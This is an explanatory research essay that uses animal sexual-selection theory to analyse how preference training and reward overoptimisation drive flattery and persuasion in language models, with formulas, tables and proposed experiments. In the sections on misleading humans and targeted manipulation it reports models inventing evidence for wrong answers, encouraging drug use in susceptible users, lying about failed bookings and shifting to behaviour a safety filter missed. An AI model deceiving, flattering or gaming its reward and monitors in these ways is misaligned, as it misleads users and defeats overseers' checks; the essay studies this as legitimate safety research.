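The content of the reward still matters a lot when the model already has relevant abilities. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained 79.5 points in Mao and colleagues' tests when correct answers earned the reward, and 4.3 when the reward was random. Much earlier in pretraining, it gained about half a point with either reward. When Qwen2.5-Math was rewarded for correct answers, its coding habit spread at first, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

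For flattery, what training rewards seems to matter more than the starting model. Whether Soubki and colleagues' model copied hints depended on how reliable the hints were, and whether OLMo 3 capitulated more or less depended on which writer was preferred. Neither case involved neutral training, because agreeing helped the first model get sums right and giving in was more typical of the preferred writer in the second. The increases under random rewards, which were neutral, concern mathematics rather than flattery.

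But these flattery experiments varied the training much more than the starting model. Blank and colleagues' two SFT checkpoints gave in at nearly the same rate before DPO, so we can learn little from them about how a more flattering starting model would change the result. Geodesic proposes fine-tuning copies of one model to show an irrelevant trait at different rates, training them all with a reward that ignores the trait, and measuring how much of it remains. With flattery as the trait and enough repeated runs to average out chance, this experiment would show how much a model's existing flattery can grow when the reward ignores it.

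## If the judge stays the same, how far does exaggeration go?

A fixed preference can greatly exaggerate a trait, even though Fisher's runaway requires a judge that changes. How far the exaggeration goes depends on how the judge responds to examples more extreme than any it has encountered, and on whether anything else selects against the trait.

### Preferences that extend past the familiar range

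An open-ended preference keeps rising with the size of the trait. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes one in a cichlid fish that lives in empty snail shells. Researchers offered the fish printed replicas that ranged up to three standard deviations above the average shell, and the fish most often preferred the most extreme ones.

Shells come from dead snails, so they can't evolve to suit the fish, and the fish rarely find such extreme ones. A preference for extreme shells therefore rarely harms the fish, which may be why selection hasn't set an upper limit on it.

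That experiment concerned shelter, but animals often prefer exaggerated traits in mates too. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* collected 40 species with mating preferences for the size or shape of a body part, and 34 of them clearly preferred exaggerated traits. Biologists may study showy species more often, so the true share could be lower.

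A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than any natural object. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, following the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, explains that animals recognise important things by a few key features whose effects can add up. An object that combines or intensifies those features can seem a clearer example of a type than any real member, even if it doesn't belong to that type. The artificial swords that females preferred in Basolo's *Priapella* study fit this description.

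Peak shift also extends a preference past the familiar range, though perhaps not very far. Rats that had learned to choose a 4:3 rectangle over a square went on to prefer a 3:2 rectangle. One explanation is that rats are attracted to shapes like the rewarded one and averse to shapes like the square, so making the rectangle slightly longer reduces the aversion more than the attraction. If both effects fade along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/3 in the ratio of the sides, and the aversion is half as strong as the attraction, the net response is 0.70 to the 4:3 shape, 0.72 to the 3:2 shape and 0.13 to a 2:1 shape. The response peaks at about 1.43 to 1 and falls for much longer shapes because they are too unlike the rewarded one.

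When a judge prefers examples with slightly more of a trait than it has seen before, its preference may keep growing as the trait gets stronger, or it may peak a little further on. The only way to tell is to test the judge on more extreme examples.

### What stops exaggeration in animals

The obvious limit is the risk to survival. A túngara frog's chucks attract bats as well as females, and Ryan notes that all males can make chucks but add them only when competing with other callers. Males can also reduce the risk by calling from water a few millimetres deep. Halfwerk, Smit and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*, varied water levels and found that males in shallower water float less well and can't inflate their vocal sacs as far. Their calls are quieter, less complex and less attractive to females.

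The receiver's perception also limits exaggeration. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference an animal can notice is proportional to the size of what it is comparing:

$$\Delta I = kI$$

Here $I$ is the size of the stimulus, $\Delta I$ is the smallest noticeable difference, and $k$ is a constant. The University of Texas at Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011) illustrates the law with oranges. Anyone can see at a glance that six oranges are more than five, but almost nobody could tell 101 from 100.

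In 2011 Akre and colleagues tested whether female túngara frogs compare calls by the ratio between their numbers of chucks or by the absolute difference. Each female heard two calls with the same whine but different numbers of chucks. If females respond to the absolute difference, a second chuck should help a male as much as a sixth. If they respond to the ratio, the second should help far more, because it doubles the total while the sixth adds only 20%. Ryan reports that ratios explained 84% of the variation in how strongly females preferred the call with more chucks, while absolute differences explained 12%. For frog-eating bats, the figures were 74% and 8%.

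Ryan calls this proportional comparison a "cognitive brake" on exaggeration. A male that already makes many chucks must add several more to stand out, and each takes effort. But Weber's law alone doesn't set a maximum, because a large enough increase is always noticeable. The bat results also raise the possibility that predation restrains long calls less than it first seems. If bats compare proportionally too, each extra chuck adds less danger than the last, just as it adds less appeal.

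These results come from controlled tests. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* reports that in a fuller setting, which included frog-biting midges, the number of chucks had no direct effect on the preferences of frogs or bats. The researchers suggest that interactions among the animals may explain the difference. Weber's law may still describe how frogs compare chucks, but chucks may matter less to the frogs' choices in the wild.

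### How the shape of a judge's taste limits a model

The exact solution for preference training lets us compare these limits. Suppose the warmth of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. One judge adds a point of reward for every extra unit of warmth. A second judge follows Weber's law, so its reward rises with the logarithm of warmth. A third gives the highest reward to a warmth of 5. In the table, the strengths of the three preferences are set so that mild training has the same effect with each judge.

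| Judge's taste | Commonest warmth at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 4 | 8 | 23 |
| Open-ended, but following Weber's law | 4 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Peaked at 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

At $\beta = 1$ the three models look identical, and they differ only under stronger pressure. So a developer who has seen a trait increase modestly under mild training can't tell whether it will level off. The calculation assumes that the model can eventually produce answers 20 standard deviations from its usual ones, which no real model would do in a single run. With an open-ended taste, the practical limit is what the model can write.

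KL divergence seems to be the natural counterpart of a trait's harm to survival. Both rise as the trait becomes more extreme, and both can balance a judge's preference. In the table, the KL penalty stops warmth at 4 when $\beta$ is 1.

The comparison with predators fails because a long tail makes a bird less likely to survive whatever its ancestors looked like, whereas KL divergence measures only how unusual an answer is for the starting model. If the starting model already flatters 92% of the time, raising that to 99.6% adds a divergence of only 0.07, while reducing it to 10% adds 1.96. The penalty therefore discourages training from removing flattery that was there before preference training began.

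The penalty is also an average over prompts, so a large change on a few prompts can add little to it. If a model goes from 1% to 99% harmful answers in 2% of its conversations and changes nothing else, the average divergence is about 0.09. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) likewise warns that very small, well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

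A penalty on the trait itself, such as lost reward for factual errors, would be a better counterpart to the way an exaggerated trait reduces an animal's survival. If a warmth level of $z$ earned $z$ points but lost $0.1z^2$, the reward would peak at $z = 5$ instead of rising indefinitely, and greater optimisation pressure would no longer push warmth past that level.

### Reward overoptimisation since 2022

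Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model keeps optimising against an imperfect judge. Asking people to score every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

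The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(k_1 - k_2 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(k_1 - k_2 \log d)$$

The coefficients $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fitted separately for each method. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the optimisation pressure.) $k_1$ describes the early gain and $k_2$ the later loss. For example, with best-of-$N$ selection, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0.2$, quality peaks at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. By a divergence of 25, all the gain is gone. The researchers fitted the best-of-$N$ formula to data from up to 1,000 answers, and the fitted formula predicted the results for up to 60,000.

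Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as true quality does, quality still rises, at half the rate of the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy could learn to score longer answers higher without limit. As with the cichlids, the preference has never been tested at the extreme.

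Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. Making the language model larger barely changed it, as the gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence and worked like stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

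The models in those experiments were small and old by current standards, but later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO. The formula fits the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, though a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well. Correcting the objective for length didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

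Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. They prove it for a simplified model in which training selects from answers of random quality, then test the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did almost equally well.

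If the rule holds, making strong optimisation safe takes a lot of data. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL budget and 40% more gain. Optimising beyond that budget adds no further gain and may do harm.

All these experiments use a gold model or an AI judge as the standard of quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second gap, between what people choose and what they want. If raters choose answers that only look right, even a reward model that copied their preferences perfectly would reward those answers.

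### When approval rises and quality doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this second gap with real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In another, the model wrote a program, and experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare approval with accuracy before and after RLHF.

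| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on users' general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. They put in as much effort after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer testing the programs written after RLHF.

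The models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators usually wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters. More time might have helped the evaluators, but many real raters spend less than three minutes on an answer.

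These models grew more persuasive without flattering anyone. A judge who can't check an answer has little reason ever to prefer a less persuasive one.

### A few susceptible users

A model trained on feedback from users can also learn to treat different judges differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in almost all the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and claiming that failed travel bookings had succeeded.

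In a simulated therapy chat, the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly with them, while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests didn't change. The average preference across judges can therefore hide a minority's taste that still shapes the model's behaviour, because the model can learn a separate response for each kind of judge. Targeting paid raters this way is harder because the model usually has no information about them.

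Penalising one exaggerated trait can also cause training to exaggerate another. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures and began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Users still gave it good ratings, and the filter was less likely to catch the new behaviour.

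The users in these experiments were language models, and some of their behaviour was unrealistic. The results show what training can do if a few users reward bad advice, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail and was more cautious about the cause.

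OpenAI found that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, largely because of the positive signals from users.

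Why the model changed is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The company believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. Lambert states as fact in his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the new signal overpowered the main rewards, which is more than OpenAI claimed.

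If OpenAI's suspicion is right, the closest animal parallel is a population that has lost its predators. Users may have liked agreement as much as before, while the penalty that kept the model from agreeing too much became weaker.

Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn model, so there is no baseline for comparing newer ones. But in Naveed and Fain's tests, the much newer GPT-5.4-mini was still often wrong when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

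### Where drift should be greatest

The biology suggests that a model should drift furthest from its intended values on traits where the judge always prefers more and nothing else penalises the increase. This is an inference from the animal evidence and the mathematics, and no study has tested it as a whole.

The part about penalties has better support. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading when the reward depended on appearing correct, and far less so when mistakes reduced the reward. The booking assistant stopped lying when the filter caught lies and switched to a behaviour the filter missed. The GPT-4o update also fits, but only if the main reward had weakened.

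There is less evidence on how judges' preferences change as a trait gets stronger. In the five-level study, people generally rated moderate warmth highest, so training directly on human ratings should increase flattery only up to a point. A reward model trained on the same ratings might not learn where that point is, especially if few of its training examples go beyond it. Meta's Llama 4 may show how far tuning for a particular group of judges can go. Lambert describes a version tuned for voters on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji and reached second place. The ordinary version, which had a more reasonable tone, later ranked far lower.

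None of these studies measured how the judge scored increasingly extreme answers before training began. Researchers could do this fairly easily with a reward model by writing answers at ten levels of flattery, extending well beyond what the starting model normally produces, and checking whether the scores level off. If they do, and strong training still pushes flattery past that level, then the judge's preference for flattery doesn't limit how far the exaggeration goes.

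Training may exaggerate persuasiveness more than flattery. People notice and dislike excessive praise, as the reaction to GPT-4o showed, but they can't object that an argument is too convincing if they don't know it is wrong.

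## What happens when the judge changes along with the model?

Developers usually freeze the reward model during a run, but judges can change from one model to the next. Developers retrain reward models and replace old AI graders with newer ones, and users grow more familiar with chatbots. In biology, receivers' preference for a signal can strengthen along with the signal, or receivers can become resistant to it. They may also start to get useful information from a signal that began as a sensory trap.

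### Runaway selection

Ronald Fisher described the runaway process in 1930. Suppose some females prefer long tails, and offspring inherit both tail length and the preference. A female who chooses a long-tailed male tends to have young that carry genes for both, so the trait and the preference become genetically correlated. When long-tailed males father more offspring, the preference spreads too, and a stronger preference favours still longer tails. Fisher expected this to continue until long tails harmed the males too much. Russell Lande in 1981 and Mark Kirkpatrick in 1982 showed mathematically that the process could work.

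A much simplified model, meant only as an illustration, needs two quantities. The trait is $z$ and the judge's taste for it is $y$. At each step they change by

$$\Delta z = 0.1\,(y - cz), \qquad \Delta y = k\,\Delta z$$

The term $cz$ is the harm the trait does to its bearer, such as the danger from predators, and $k$ is how much the taste changes for each unit of change in the trait. In Lande's genetic model, the counterpart of $k$ is the genetic covariance between taste and trait divided by the genetic variance of the trait. The table starts from $z = 0$ and $y = 1$, with $c = 0.5$.

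| k | Trait after 10 steps | Taste after 10 steps | Trait after 100 steps | Trait settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed judge) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10.0 | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 60.7 | Never |

The taste always equals $1 + kz$, so growth stops when $1 + kz = cz$, which gives $z = 1/(c-k)$. That point exists only if $k$ is smaller than $c$. When they are equal, the trait grows by the same amount at every step, and when $k$ is larger, it grows faster and faster. After ten steps the four traits are still close together, but the tastes have clearly separated, so measuring the judge as well as the trait can give an earlier warning of runaway.

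Simulations produce runaway easily. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display both increased until they reached a limit the researchers had set, as long as neither had a drawback.

Evidence from real animals is weaker. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014) pooled earlier studies and found that genetic correlations between preference and trait were rare and generally weak. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, cites another count that found a link in 63% of 43 studies, but puts the typical correlation at only 0.05 to 0.21. If preference and trait vary equally, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to $k = 0.2$, so the trait would become more exaggerated than under a fixed judge but would still settle unless it did very little harm to the animal.

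In the same species of fruit fly, *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences* reports that the genes of attractive males tend to produce choosy females, while *Hemiclonal analysis of interacting phenotypes in male and female Drosophila melanogaster* reports the opposite.

Defenders of Fisher's process reply, in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016), that most experiments were too small to detect the correlation. They have a point, since even an ordinary correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 pairs of measurements to detect 80% of the time, and genetic correlations usually take more. But the small size of those experiments isn't evidence that the correlation exists.

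Roff also studied the effects of mate choice in sand crickets. In some lines, each female mated with whichever of two calling males she preferred. In others, she mated with a random male. Females strongly preferred males that spent more time calling, yet calling time hadn't increased by the eleventh generation. Roff's simulations suggest that the genes affecting calling time also affected other parts of the song, and that selection on those parts cancelled the expected increase. Preference did weaken in the random lines, as expected if choosing helps to maintain it.

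### Chase-away selection

In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice proposed a process they called chase-away selection. A male trait exploits an existing bias and induces females to mate more often than is good for them. Selection then favours females that are harder to persuade, which in turn favours males with a stronger signal. The trait becomes exaggerated, as in runaway selection, but here the females evolve resistance to it.

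There is evidence for this in insects. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* describes an experiment on decorated crickets, whose males give females a parcel of food at mating. The researchers kept some populations with more males than females and others with more females. They gave females gifts from their own population or from the opposite kind. How long a female fed depended on both her own population and the gift's, so both sexes seem to have evolved. The paper also cites female water striders with spines that help them avoid harmful struggles before mating, and fruit flies that have become less sensitive to proteins in semen that harm them.

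Others doubt that such arms races are common. Eberhard (2004), in *Male–female conflict and genitalia*, reports that the account's predictions failed in insects and spiders. Rowe, Cameron and Day (2005), in *Escalation, Retreat, and Female Indifference as Alternative Outcomes of Sexually Antagonistic Coevolution*, found a gap in the theory itself. In their model, the chance that a female mates with a male she meets is

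$$P(\text{mate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S(z-T)}}$$

where $z$ is the male's trait, $T$ is her threshold (the trait value at which she mates half the time) and $S$ is her sensitivity to differences in the trait. Earlier models let only the threshold evolve.

Suppose that a female's sensitivity $S$ is 1 and her threshold $T$ is 3. A male with a trait of 5 mates 88% of the time, but the female would do best to accept half of her encounters. She can do this by raising her threshold to 5, but a male with a trait of 7 would then mate 88% of the time, so the race continues. She can also let her sensitivity fall to zero. She then still mates half the time, but the race stops because a bigger trait no longer helps any male.

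When Rowe and colleagues let both quantities evolve, arms races became much less common, and females often evolved indifference. The main exception was when natural selection acted strongly on the female's senses for other reasons. A female that needs to see red to find food, for example, can't easily become indifferent to red males.

Females may also evolve tolerance, which *Reduction of female copulatory damage by resilin represents evidence for tolerance* distinguishes from resistance. A tolerant female suffers less harm from mating but doesn't make mating any harder for the male, so her tolerance puts no selection pressure on males to change.

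### When a trap becomes an honest signal

The goodeids, a family of Mexican fish, may show a third outcome. Males of some species have a yellow band at the end of the tail, which looks like a wriggling larva when the tail moves. In 2005 Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez reported that females of all six species they tested spent more time near males with conspicuous bands. These included species whose own males have no band, so the attraction seems to have evolved before the band did.

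The feeding response followed a different pattern. Fish from species with little or no band bit at banded tails, and fish from one of these species attacked a banded tail before they attacked a real larva. Fish from species with the most elaborate bands made few feeding responses, but the females were still attracted to banded males. These females seem to have come to distinguish food from mates, whereas becoming less responsive to everything yellow and wriggling would have made them miss meals.

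Macías Garcia and Ramirez argue that the band is now an honest signal because it puts a physical burden on males. In one species, males had an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tail damage, compared with 1.6 in females, and males that regrew more of a clipped fin lost more weight. If only healthy males can sustain a bright band, females can learn something about a male's health from it.

This last step is the least certain. The experiments showed that the bands put males at a disadvantage, but they didn't test whether females that choose brighter bands have healthier offspring. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, therefore treats the change from cheat to honest signal as an intriguing possibility.

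### Judges that follow the model

None of these biological models applies directly to AI training, because they all involve mating. But $k$ can still be above zero if a change in the language model shifts the judge's taste in the same direction. A frozen reward model doesn't change, so its $k$ is zero.

If a developer builds each new reward model, which acts as the judge, from its latest assistant, and that assistant has become more flattering, the new judge may favor flattery more from the start. Reward models inherit some values from the language models they are built from, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with flattery over successive generations. The nearest result comes from a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues. According to *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), that study found that training language models on their own outputs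 made the models favor their own writing more.

In self-rewarding training, the model is its own judge. In the version that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the exact solution for preference training gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta \log \pi_t(y\mid x)} \;=\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

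Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, a flattering one with a probability of 60% and a frank one with 40%, and that $\beta = 1$. Each round squares the odds, so the probability of the flattering answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the first model had remained the judge for all three rounds, it would have reached only 84%. With the changing judge, a flattering answer that started at 40% would fall to 4% after three rounds.

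On this calculation, self-rewarding training strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. This helps when the most likely answer is also the best one, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers theoretical guarantees for the method. But it could entrench flattery in a model that already flatters most of the time. This example is an inference from the formula. Real flattery is spread over many wordings, so the effect might be much weaker in practice.

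### Traits across generations of models

Roe and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of runaway. They gave a model a trait, trained a second model on its outputs, trained a third on the second's outputs, and so on. The seven traits included sycophancy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"). GPT-4o-mini scored each trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

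With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. The few increases were fragile. The "lucky" trait grew in one setup with 24 starting examples but fell almost to zero with 26. Sycophancy grew in one run, and when the researchers repeated that run with the same first model but new random seeds, it grew again in five of ten attempts. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in none. Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers amplified traits in only 12 of 270 trials.

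Repeated DPO, by contrast, reliably strengthened traits when each cycle continued from the latest model, sometimes to an extreme. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers came from the original one. Most of the "lucky" models remained coherent, though in some DPO runs sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then they stopped growing after the second cycle.

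The algebra of DPO suggests why restarting matters. Let $d$ be how far the trait's log-odds have moved from the original model. If the latest model writes every preferred answer and the original writes every rejected one, the reward that explains the labels favours the trait by $d$. Training on that reward adds $\beta d$ to wherever the cycle starts:

$$d_{\text{next}} = (1+\beta)\,d \;\;\text{(continuing)}, \qquad d_{\text{next}} = \beta d \;\;\text{(restarting)}$$

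With $\beta = 0.5$, a shift of 1 grows to about 5.1 after four more cycles if training continues, and shrinks to 0.06 if it restarts. Fine-tuning on the previous model's answers can at best copy them, which leaves $d$ unchanged. Common DPO settings correspond to a $\beta$ of around 10 in this notation, at which the trait should grow even with restarts, so this explanation works only if real training stops far short of the exact solution.

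Amplification was less common than theory had suggested. Roe and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated training must amplify a model's existing biases. Ren's team supported the proof with a DPO experiment on answer length. The new results suggest that the proof's assumptions often fail in practice, at least for small models and datasets.

The experiment is also only a partial test of runaway. The researchers labelled the latest model's answers as better instead of having a judge compare them, so they built in a preference that follows the model and measured its effect. They ran the DPO test on four traits, which didn't include sycophancy. No one has yet measured whether repeated preference training makes sycophancy run away.

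### Judges that resist

Retraining a reward model on the latest model's answers should usually produce resistance, as long as the people or programs labelling the answers keep the same standards. If the model has learned to earn high scores with bad answers, the new comparisons include those answers, and the labellers can mark them down. In the worked example, resistance corresponds to a negative $k$. With $k = -0.5$, the trait settles at 1, half its level under a fixed judge.

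In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a new reward model in each of four rounds, using a larger "gold" reward model's comparisons of answers from the latest language model. In the first round, the gold score, their measure of true quality, fell below zero under strong optimisation. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under equally strong optimisation, as long as each round restarted from the SFT model. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest.

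Most of the gains had levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. A better judge doesn't necessarily undo what the model learned from an earlier one. Models that continued from the previous round did much worse, and one version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept getting new data.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, similarly found that retraining the reward model over five rounds curbed a bias but slowed improvements in quality.

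These results look more like the indifference in Rowe and colleagues' model than an arms race. One reason may be the way reward models learn. A Bradley–Terry judge compares two answers, so any threshold cancels:

$$\sigma\big(S(z_1-T) - S(z_2-T)\big) = \sigma\big(S(z_1-z_2)\big)$$

Such a judge can give flattery more or less weight, but it can't require a higher level of it before approving. Thumbs-up ratings are different because a user judges one answer at a time. A user who has grown used to warm replies may give a thumbs-up only to a warmer one, and training on those ratings would then push warmth higher. If chase-away selection happens in feedback training, it is more likely with absolute ratings than with comparisons. This is an inference from the formulas, and no study seems to have compared the two kinds of feedback over several generations.

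It may also be harder to make a judge indifferent to agreement than to length. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' bias toward agreement, they lost helpful agreement too. In Rowe and colleagues' terms, the judge needs its sensitivity to agreement for another purpose, which makes an arms race more likely.

A judge could instead learn to tell the useful cases from the misleading ones, as the goodeids seem to have done. It would then give agreement a high score only when the user was right. Some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested separate right suggestions from wrong ones much better than others do, but they aren't successive generations of one judge. There seems to be no measured case of a flattering signal becoming honest through repeated training.

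### Do users' tastes change?

Users could push $k$ in either direction. People who talk to agreeable assistants every day might come to expect agreement or tire of it. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues proposed a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, people pick up beliefs from models, and the next models learn from those people. Roe and colleagues, who summarise that work, suggest that users' preferences could drift towards existing models in the same way. Qiu's team examined past model changes and ran a simulation, but both concerned beliefs rather than a liking for flattery.

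No one seems to have directly measured how users' taste for flattery changes with exposure. Experiments have found that people trust a sycophantic model more after talking to it, but a single session can't show whether they later want more praise, less, or the same amount. A suitable study would recruit people who rarely use chatbots, assign them to assistants with different levels of flattery for several months, and ask them to rate the same answers at the start and end.

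Users might also become tolerant of flattery. Someone who learns to ignore an assistant's compliments is harder to mislead, but may still give the friendly answer a thumbs-up. As with tolerant female insects, the harm would fall while selection for the trait continued. Researchers would therefore learn little about how users' ratings affect the next model by asking them whether they see through flattery.

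### What each outcome would look like in the data

Flattery can increase from one model to the next under several of these processes, so a graph of sycophancy scores doesn't show which one caused the increase. Researchers also have to test each generation of judges on the same set of answers.

| Outcome | Flattery in successive models | How successive judges score the same answers |
|---|---|---|
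| Fixed judge | Rises, then usually settles | No change |
| Runaway | Keeps rising, perhaps faster each time | Each extra unit of flattery earns more than before |
| Chase-away | Keeps rising | A given level of flattery earns less approval, but more flattery still helps |
| Indifference | Levels off or falls | Flattery makes less and less difference |
| Honest signal | Deserved praise continues, undeserved praise declines | Praise earns a higher score only when the user's work is good |

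Researchers could also pair judges with models from other generations, much as the cricket researchers swapped gifts between populations. If the process is chase-away, an early judge should rate a late model's answers higher than the late judge does. If it is runaway, the late judge should rate them higher.

Flattery may also increase for reasons other than a change in the judge, such as more flattering examples in supervised fine-tuning. To rule this out, researchers could train the same starting model against each generation of judge and compare the results.

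## Which interventions reduce the drift, and do they last?

Preference training makes flattery more common when the judge rewards it and the model already produces some of it. Developers can therefore try to correct the judge, start from a less flattering model, change what the model learns from the same data, or reward another trait such as honesty. Researchers have tried all four, but on different models and with different tests, so the results don't show which works best.

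### Correcting the judge's scores

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. When the user is wrong, the trained model must agree no more often than the starting model did. Of the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary preference training would have produced, which keeps as much as possible of what that training teaches.

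This turns out to be the same as ordinary training with a penalty $\lambda$ on every agreeing answer. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two effects cancel when

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

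If corrections already have the higher average, the penalty is zero.

When every agreeing answer earns one extra point, the penalty needed to keep agreement from rising is one point. In the earlier example, where 1% of agreeing answers were highly persuasive, the penalty needed is 0 at $\beta = 1$, 0.74 at $\beta = 2$ and 1.47 at $\beta = 3$. A penalty chosen for mild training will therefore be too low if the developer later trains harder. With a penalty of 0.74 at $\beta = 3$, agreement rises from 20% to 69%.

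The penalty also controls only how often the model agrees, not which agreeing answers training favours, because it lowers all their scores equally. At $\beta = 3$ the correct penalty holds agreement at 20%, but the persuasive answers grow from 1% of agreeing answers to 99.7%. By this calculation, users would see no more false endorsements than before but would find them much harder to recognise.

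Shapira and colleagues' measure of agreement doesn't account for whether the user is right, so they apply the penalty only to prompts that contain a false belief. Penalizing agreement on every prompt would also discourage correct agreement. Suppose a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model agrees 90% of the time, and agreement rightly earns one extra point of reward. Training at $\beta = 3$ without a penalty raises the rate to 99.4%. With a two-point penalty on all agreement, the same training lowers the rate from 90% to 31%.

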